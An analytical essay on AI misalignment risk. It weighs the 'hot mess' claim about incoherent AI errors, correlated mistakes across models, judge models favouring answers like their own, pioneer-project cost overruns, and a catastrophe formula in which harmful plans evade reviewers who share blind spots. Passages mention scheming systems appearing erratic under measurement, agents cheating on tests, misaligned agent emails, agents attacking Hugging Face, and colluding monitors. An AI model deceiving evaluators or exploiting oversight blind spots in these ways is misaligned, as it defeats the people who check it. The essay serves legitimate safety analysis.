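*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) identifies a more technical problem with the main comparisons between models of different sizes. Each answer in those tests was a single letter, and the KL formula's average of many letters is almost identical to the most common one. So if the most common answer is right, the formula gives a bias of nearly zero and counts all the error as variance, however rarely the model makes a mistake. For a model that answers every question correctly eight times out of nine, the share of error counted as variance is 100%. For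 one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine, it is only 12.5%, even though that model is just as consistent.

Using squared differences does not solve this. If a model always gives either the right answer or one particular wrong answer, its error-incoherence on that question equals its chance of being right. A larger model could therefore score as more incoherent partly because it is more accurate. This effect is less likely to explain the finding about length, because models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about longest.

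*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes comparing an agent's variance with the largest variance possible at its level of accuracy. For example, an agent that completes the same half of its tasks every time has zero variance, while an agent with a 50% chance on every task has the largest variance possible at that accuracy. This measure separates consistency from ability, but it doesn't show whether the failures have a common cause.

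The essay also disputes how the paper presents its findings on model size, which it considers mixed at best. In Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, error-incoherence fell as size increased in four of five question groups and rose slightly in the hardest. The research team agreed in a reply that some of the writing had overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence, and that the word "coherence" had caused confusion. They suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Their revised summary of *The Hot Mess of AI* describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

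### Wrong answers and wrong goals

According to the essay, the small networks that imitated an optimizer were biased because they lacked ability, not because they were pursuing a conflicting goal. The same is usually true of a person who gets a chemistry question wrong. The networks' bias is therefore weak evidence about whether a highly capable system would pursue the wrong goal. A scheming system might also seem friendly but erratic while researchers were measuring it.

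Varied behaviour does not rule out a consistent goal either. One commenter pointed out that the best strategy in some games is to choose moves at random. In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, a player who always made the same move would be easy to beat, so an expert trying to win would play unpredictably.

Another commenter defended the paper's reasoning, arguing that a very capable system that had learned the wrong goal would usually know the best way to pursue it and would do so consistently. The game-playing system that always ran to the right, whether or not the coin was there, failed this way. Scattered failures are therefore some evidence against this kind of misalignment, although the commenter thought the paper's evidence about much more capable AI was extremely weak.

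Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning its state changes step by step according to a rule, and almost no possible dynamical systems optimize a fixed goal. The essay quotes the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, which pointed out that almost none of them produce grammatical English either, yet language models do. The argument overlooks that training does not pick a system at random, a weakness critics also found in counting arguments for AI doom.

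The idea behind the paper comes from a 2023 survey by one of its researchers, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, in which 15 people helped list and rank 60 animals, humans, institutions and AI models. Some ranked the list by intelligence and others by coherence, and the more intelligent entries tended to rank as less coherent. A reader replied in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* that humans sabotage themselves too but still control the fate of gorillas.

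### When the objective itself is wrong

Hägele and colleagues describe the most important limitation themselves. They divide bias into two parts: the difference between what a model does and what its training objective calls for, and the difference between that objective and what the developers intended. The argument that optimization causes harm is about the second part, which comes from a faulty proxy. They believe this part played no meaningful role in their tasks. That is reasonable for science questions with known answers, but less so for programming, where passing tests is only a proxy for writing good software.

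The researchers worry that the bias from a wrong objective could come to dominate as models improve. If a faulty objective always contributes a bias of 1, a weak model with a further bias of 2 and a variance of 9 would have a total error (bias squared plus variance) of 18, half of it from variance. A much stronger model with no further bias and a variance of 0.01 would have a total error of only 1.01, but 99% of it would be systematic. The researchers therefore see their results as a reason to give relatively more attention to reward hacking and badly specified goals.

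Assuming a fixed bias may also be too optimistic, because stronger optimization can make a faulty proxy more damaging. In the earlier example, one plan in 1,000 scored 10 but was worth −10. In the next table, the target is the average value the search would reach if there were no bad plans.

| Plans compared | Chance that a bad plan wins | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 37% |
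| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | Less than 0.01% |

A developer who tested the system with 100 plans might attribute an occasional disaster to chance, but the same flaw in the proxy makes failure almost certain with 10,000. Scattered failures under moderate optimization therefore don't rule out systematic failure under strong optimization.

### Scattered behaviour can do one-sided damage

More random variation in an agent's behaviour can make outcomes worse on average. Suppose the agent's departures from a working plan average zero, and each causes a loss equal to the square of its size, whatever its direction. If the departures have a standard deviation of 1, the average loss is 1. Doubling the standard deviation raises the average loss to 4.

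Tasks with many steps often work like this, because there are far more ways to get a step wrong than right. If an agent needs to complete 20 steps and has a 95% chance of getting each one right, it will complete them all only 36% of the time. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) studied 11 families of leading models and found that successful attempts at a task tend to use tools in similar ways. Random choices can gradually lead an agent away from this pattern until it fails at a task it is capable of doing. (The causal part of this finding assumes that differences between runs really are random.)

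Even when misconduct is rare, an agent that acts many times can also be likely to misbehave at least once. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examined emails that AI agents sent while doing business with one another. The model with the lowest rate of misaligned emails had a rate of 3.5%, but every model sent at least one in at least half of its runs. If each email independently had a 3.5% chance of being misaligned, an agent that sent 20 emails would have a 51% chance of sending at least one misaligned email.

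Hägele and colleagues illustrate the industrial accidents they have in mind with an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. The distraction is random, but almost no random distraction would make the plant safer. Unreliability offers some protection against deliberate harm, because an agent with a 95% chance of completing each step would also fail at most harmful plans that needed 20 steps. The protection would be much weaker if the agent could keep trying, or if thousands of copies tried at once.

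All of this variation differs from a forecaster's uncertainty. A model might give the same answer every time, but someone who had never seen the answer would be unsure what it was. A model might also fail at random in 10% of its attempts, and someone who knew this could confidently predict about 100,000 failures in a million independent attempts. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates variation between runs from uncertainty about an agent's true performance. More testing reduces the uncertainty but doesn't make the agent less erratic. So evidence that failures are scattered is not, by itself, a reason to forecast a wider range of possible futures.

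### Different models share errors

One model's mistakes will cancel out another's only if the mistakes are independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. In a second dataset, a leaderboard of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

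This helps to explain how errors can be both scattered and systematic. A model might answer a question correctly six times out of ten and choose the same tempting wrong option the other four times. Its error-incoherence, measured with squared differences, would be 60%, even though it always made the same mistake. Other models might make that mistake too.

The rate at which models agree when both are wrong can also exaggerate the danger if they are seldom wrong together. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong but are both wrong on only 1%, where they always give the same wrong answer. Their agreement when both are wrong is 100%. A measure in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) divides by all the questions that at least one model gets wrong, and would give 1/19, or about 5%.

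Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, allow for the fact that accurate models will often agree simply because they are right. Their measure of similarity is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two independent models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree about 81.3% of the time. If they agreed 90% of the time, κ, which measures agreement beyond that expected level, would be 0.46. Goel and colleagues used κ to compare models of similar accuracy from different developers, drawing on 130 models and two sets of questions. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of the similarity.

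Shared errors greatly reduce the benefit of asking several models. If each model's error has variance σ² and any two errors have a correlation of ρ (rho), the average of n models has an error variance of

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Averaging the three forecasts would reduce the variance of the error by only about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent. Adding more models with similarly correlated errors could reduce it by at most 23%. Some correlation is unavoidable because surprising events make every forecaster wrong in the same direction, but the paper cites typical figures of only 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

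Majority voting also fails to correct errors that many models share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly. But a majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Shared errors could also affect people who never use the models. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If every firm ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates, so the models' agreement in rejecting them may not all have been error.

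Shared errors matter most to the argument about optimization when one AI system checks another. Goel and colleagues used nine models as judges and found that each gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters judged a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions. If developers use a judge like this to select answers, selection will favour mistakes that the judge can't detect. Goel and colleagues caution that they have shown a correlation, not a cause, and that they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

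## From one system's choices to outcomes for the world

An AI system's mistake becomes a catastrophe only if someone lets the system act on it, everyone who might stop it misses it or reacts too late, and the damage can't be repaired. There has been no AI catastrophe to study, so we can't measure how often this happens. But companies and governments have long chosen among uncertain new projects, and researchers have compared the results with what planners expected.

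### What the first plant of its kind costs

Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981), in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, studied 44 chemical, oil and minerals plants in North America for RAND, a US research organisation. Most used some technology that nobody had used commercially before. The researchers had 106 cost estimates for 40 of the plants, made at stages from early research to completed engineering. They removed the effects of inflation, changes in a plant's size or products, new regulations, strikes and bad weather, so the remaining gaps between estimated and actual costs came from the estimates themselves.

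Engineers expected early estimates to be rough but right on average. The table gives each estimate as a percentage of what the plant actually cost.

| Stage of estimate | Number of estimates | Range engineers expected | Average found | One standard deviation either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (research) | 7 | 60–140% | 49% | 27–72% |
| 1 | 18 | 70–130% | 62% | 40–85% |
| 2 | 30 | 80–120% | 78% | 63–92% |
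| 3 | 27 | 90–110% | 83% | 71–95% |
| 4 (engineering complete) | 24 | 95–105% | 93% | 85–101% |

The lowest estimate was less than 20% of the actual cost, while the highest was only about 10% above it. If novelty had only made costs harder to predict, the estimates should have been too high about as often as too low. Estimates were also lower for plants that used more new technology. With other factors held constant, a plant that spent half its budget on commercially unproven technology had an estimate about 15 percentage points lower, relative to its actual cost, than a plant that spent nothing on it.

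New plants also produced less than planned, especially those with new process steps. In the second six months after start-up, the nine plants with no new steps averaged 94% of their intended capacity, compared with 66% for plants with at least one. The number of new steps predicted output better than the share of steps that were new. Merrow and colleagues explain that each step in a process plant feeds the next, so one failure can stop the whole plant.

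These were mostly financial failures. About a quarter of the plants ran at half capacity or less, and most of the firms that permanently lowered their expectations for a plant reported losing money on it. The study measured cost and output, so it cannot show whether new plants had more accidents. It does show that the things planners overlook can be mostly unfavorable, which is evidence against expecting surprises from a new technology to help about as often as they hurt. But a company that builds a disappointing plant usually loses no more than it invested.

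### Omission, selection or deception

Merrow and colleagues blame missing information. Early in a project, engineers have not yet designed many of the parts the plant will need. An estimator can't include the cost of an extra cleaning step before anyone knows that impurities will build up, and discoveries like this usually raise the total cost. This explanation would apply even to a company considering only one plant, so it makes a pioneer plant a case of failure by default.

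Quirk and Terasawa (1986), in *Sample selection and cost underestimation bias in pioneer projects*, show that unbiased estimates would produce the same pattern, because companies use them to decide what to build. Suppose a plant will cost $100 million, and its owners will build it only if the estimate is no higher than that. If the estimate is equally likely to be $80 million, $100 million or $120 million, it is right on average. But the owners build only in the first two cases, where the estimates average $90 million, so the average overrun is $10 million. If the possible estimates were $50 million, $100 million and $150 million, the average overrun would be $25 million. *The Winner's Curse and Cost Estimation Bias in Pioneer Projects*, a working paper that Quirk and Terasawa first circulated in 1984, also concludes that the bias grows with uncertainty about the cost.

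Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, estimated how large this effect might be using 461 road and rail projects that competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan for 2010–2021. They treated the official figures as the true costs and benefits, added random errors, and had a computer pick the 100 projects with the highest ratio of estimated benefits to estimated costs. The chosen projects cost about 15% more than estimated when the errors were about 30%, and about 30% more when the errors were about 50%. When they made ten copies of the list, used errors of 40% and selected only a tenth of the projects, costs were almost 40% above the estimates. They cite a survey of 21 studies of real projects in which average overruns ranged from zero to 50%, so selection alone could produce overruns of the usual size.

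It is less clear that selection can explain the pioneer plants' cost overruns. An overrun of 40% means the estimate was 71% of the final cost, which is within the range of RAND's middle stages. But the earliest estimates averaged 49% of the final cost, an overrun of about 104%. Although that average comes from only seven estimates, and the companies may have rejected far more than nine ideas out of ten, missing information probably caused part of the error.

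In *Survival of the Un-fittest*, the economic geographer Bent Flyvbjerg (2013) argues that the worst infrastructure gets built because promoters deliberately understate costs and overstate benefits to get their projects approved. Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that substantial evidence of deception exists, but they show that overruns don't prove it.

The two explanations lead to different conclusions about harm relative to baseline. In the Swedish simulation, the chosen projects fell short of their forecasts but were still much better than projects picked at random. Eliasson and Fosgerau prove that this holds in general if better projects tend to get better forecasts and the random part of the forecast is unrelated to a project's quality. But promoters of poor projects have the most to gain from exaggerating, which would create the link between large errors and low true value that makes selection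 harmful. An AI agent that cheats on its tests resembles the promoter more than the honest estimator.

Planners can correct for past errors if they have enough comparable projects. Merrow and colleagues explained 83% of the variation in the accuracy of plants' cost estimates using facts about the plants and the estimates, many of which planners know early on. As Eliasson and Fosgerau point out, adding the same percentage to every project's cost doesn't change how the projects rank, so planners also need to know which kinds of project have the larger bias. RAND could learn this from dozens of completed plants, but nobody has a similar record for AI systems more capable than any built so far.

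### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to survive AI's mistakes, much as most of the pioneer plants' owners survived theirs. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. Electricity did not show up clearly in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to reorganise their buildings and workforce. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it in at most 3.5% of working hours.

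Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most serious. Organisations that predict crime or child abuse, for example, mostly still use simple, decades-old statistical methods, partly because more complex models are hard to test.

Slow adoption gives people time to find a system's flaws, including rare ones that a short test would miss, while few people depend on it. Narayanan and Kapoor apply this reasoning to the hypothetical AI that turns the world into paperclips. They argue that a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them or ignore traffic laws, and its owners would shut it down long before anyone gave it control of anything important.

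Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies, customers and regulators also select, and that they often select against harm. Among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and now has the best safety record. Its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety contributed to these results, although a handful of companies is too few to establish that. They say it is too early to tell how much Tesla's attitude to safety will hurt the company.

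They don't expect to make AI systems share human values reliably. They also warn against having a person approve every decision, because the person either starts approving everything without thinking or loses business to a less careful competitor. They would rather limit what a system can do when it goes wrong, by giving it only the access it needs, making its actions reversible and stopping it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. Stock exchanges adopted automatic halts of this kind after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which high-speed trading programs probably played a part.

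The argument from early testing depends on the flaw showing up early. A trial would reveal a flaw that does occasional damage at every scale, but not one that appears only when the system gains more power. Yudkowsky's smile-seeking system, for example, would pass its trials while it was weak. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that developers can treat deception as an engineering problem by examining the inside of a system and using other AI systems to catch it, and that many defences work whatever the system intends. This reply is stronger if the checking systems are about as capable as the one they check.

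There is also a counterexample to their view that the risks come mainly from deployment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, so no customer or regulator had yet had a chance to reject them. The attack still supports their advice to limit access, because agents that could not reach other companies' computers could not have attacked Hugging Face.

### When correction fails

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples shows how a faulty system can pass its checks. The American company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The historical records Epic used to build and test the tool included this information, but it was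 not available when a doctor needed a prediction. The tests relied on the same information as the tool, so more testing on those records would have made Epic more confident without improving the tool. Comparing predictions with patients' illnesses in hospitals revealed the mistake, but by then doctors were already using the tool.

Competition can also reward the wrong thing. A carmaker quickly gets the blame for a crash, but nobody can easily show that a social media feed harmed a particular teenager. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that markets and regulators have corrected social media much less well than transport, and that pressure from TikTok led rival companies to rely more on recommendation algorithms. A company that measures its success by viewing time has the same flawed proxy as its software. Customers can correct harm by leaving when they notice it and suffer it themselves, but they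 may have no reason to leave when it falls on other people or appears years later.

Software security has a similar problem. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, writes in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) that a security bug costs its developer nothing until someone exploits it, and even then other people often pay, while new features bring in money directly. He thinks AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers, because it makes bugs cheaper to fix and could give even a small hospital round-the-clock security staff.

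Regulators have often ended races of this kind. Narayanan and Kapoor mention steamboats, mines, meatpacking and clothing factories, where companies competed at the expense of safety until regulation forced them to bear the costs of their carelessness. But a harmful practice can be corrected afterwards only if enough people and institutions survive the harm to correct it. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this limit in the case of a company so powerful that its failure could bring down civilisation. They recommend spreading power among many companies and systems, although this would help less if the systems made the same mistakes, as different language models often do. Their analysis excludes military AI.

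### Multiplying the three probabilities

These disputes fit into a simple formula, in which the vertical bar means "given that":

P(catastrophe) = P(harmful choice) × P(not caught | harmful choice) × P(cannot be undone | harmful choice that was not caught).

Suppose 1% of an AI system's possible plans would do serious harm. Three reviewers examine the plan it proposes, and each misses 10% of harmful plans. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss a harmful plan 0.1% of the time (0.1³ = 0.001). A harmful plan that gets past them has a 10% chance of causing damage that is permanent and severe enough to count as a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is therefore one in a million.

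Now suppose that 5% of harmful plans have a flaw that none of the reviewers can see, while each reviewer still misses 10% of harmful plans in total. The chance that all three miss a harmful plan is now about 5%, and the risk of catastrophe is one in 20,000, or 50 times as high. Testing the reviewers one at a time would not reveal the difference, because each still misses 10%. A fourth reviewer would cut the risk to a tenth if the reviewers' mistakes were independent, but would barely change it if the fourth could not see the flaw either.

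Barak is fairly optimistic about this part of the problem. He thinks current AI models have "bounded misalignment", meaning they misunderstand a task or pursue it wrongly but don't secretly work toward an unrelated goal. A model told to monitor another should therefore do so rather than collude with it, and developers can catch more failures by adding monitors. He notes that extra monitors would be useless if they all colluded. The reviewer example shows that they could also be useless if they had all learned the same mistake.

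Searching for plans that can pass the checks makes the problem worse. Suppose the system compares many plans, discards any that a reviewer rejects, and carries out the highest-scoring plan that remains. Suppose also that harmful plans score higher than safe ones because the score omits the harm. The table gives the risk of catastrophe.

| Plans compared | Reviewers make independent mistakes | Reviewers share a blind spot |
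|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.005% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.9% |

When the system searches 10,000 plans and the reviewers share a blind spot, a harmful plan almost always gets through, and the only protection left is the 90% chance that people can repair the damage. Even three independent reviewers become less effective, because the system is more likely to find a plan that they all miss, much as the attacker in the computer-security example exploits the defenders' mistakes.

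The result depends on the assumption that harmful plans score higher than safe ones. If they didn't, comparing 10,000 plans would carry almost the same risk as considering only one. Developers could stop the system from submitting plan after plan, or treat repeated rejections as a warning.

All three probabilities have to refer to the kind of harm in question. People repair most software errors, but that rate may not hold for errors that have escaped several checks. It may be too high because those errors have had longer to spread, or too low because a mistake that nobody notices is often small. The probabilities may also affect each other. If AI systems started making harmful choices more often, their owners would probably watch them more closely, so a rise in the first probability could lower the second.

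### Which probability each side disputes

Evidence that optimization makes harmful choices more likely justifies a higher estimate of catastrophe, unless people respond with enough added protection to offset it. If the chance of a harmful choice rose from 1% to 50% and nothing else changed, the risk of catastrophe would be 50 times as high. It would rise from one in a million to one in 20,000 with independent reviewers and a single proposed plan, and from one in 20,000 to one in 400 with reviewers who share a blind spot. People who agree completely about how AI systems choose could therefore still disagree about whether to be alarmed.

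Cowen sees no reason to expect AI to be biased toward destructive options. Turner and Grace also dispute the probability of a harmful choice because they doubt that AI systems must search for extremes. Narayanan and Kapoor think systems that optimize a single goal over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous, but they rely mainly on the other two probabilities being low.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect all three to be high for the same reason. A system far more capable than people could find a harmful plan, hide it from its reviewers and prevent anyone from reversing it. Low failure rates observed in weaker systems would then reveal little about any of the three. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise, since they don't think AI will become meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them. They offer some predictions that could prove them wrong. For example, they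 predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. (They give little weight to tests in which people give up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily.)

They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it with an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 thought had a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the matter. But a speculative risk isn't necessarily negligible, since a 10% chance that the true risk is 30% still amounts to a 3% risk.

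Barak thinks the probability of a harmful choice could change quickly once AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. He expects misalignment to either grow or shrink in this process, because staying the same would require an unlikely balance. Over 20 generations, a 10% decrease per generation would leave about an eighth of the original misalignment, while a 10% increase would multiply it almost sevenfold. He is optimistic that developers can make it shrink, but says this remains to be seen.

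The formula describes a disaster that follows from a single choice, and Barak doubts that this is the most likely way for AI to go badly. He would bet on a "hot mess", in which many causes combine and nobody can point to one decisive event. The outcome would then depend on whether institutions can correct many small harms as fast as they accumulate. Even if each harm had almost no chance of being permanent, people might be unable to undo them all.
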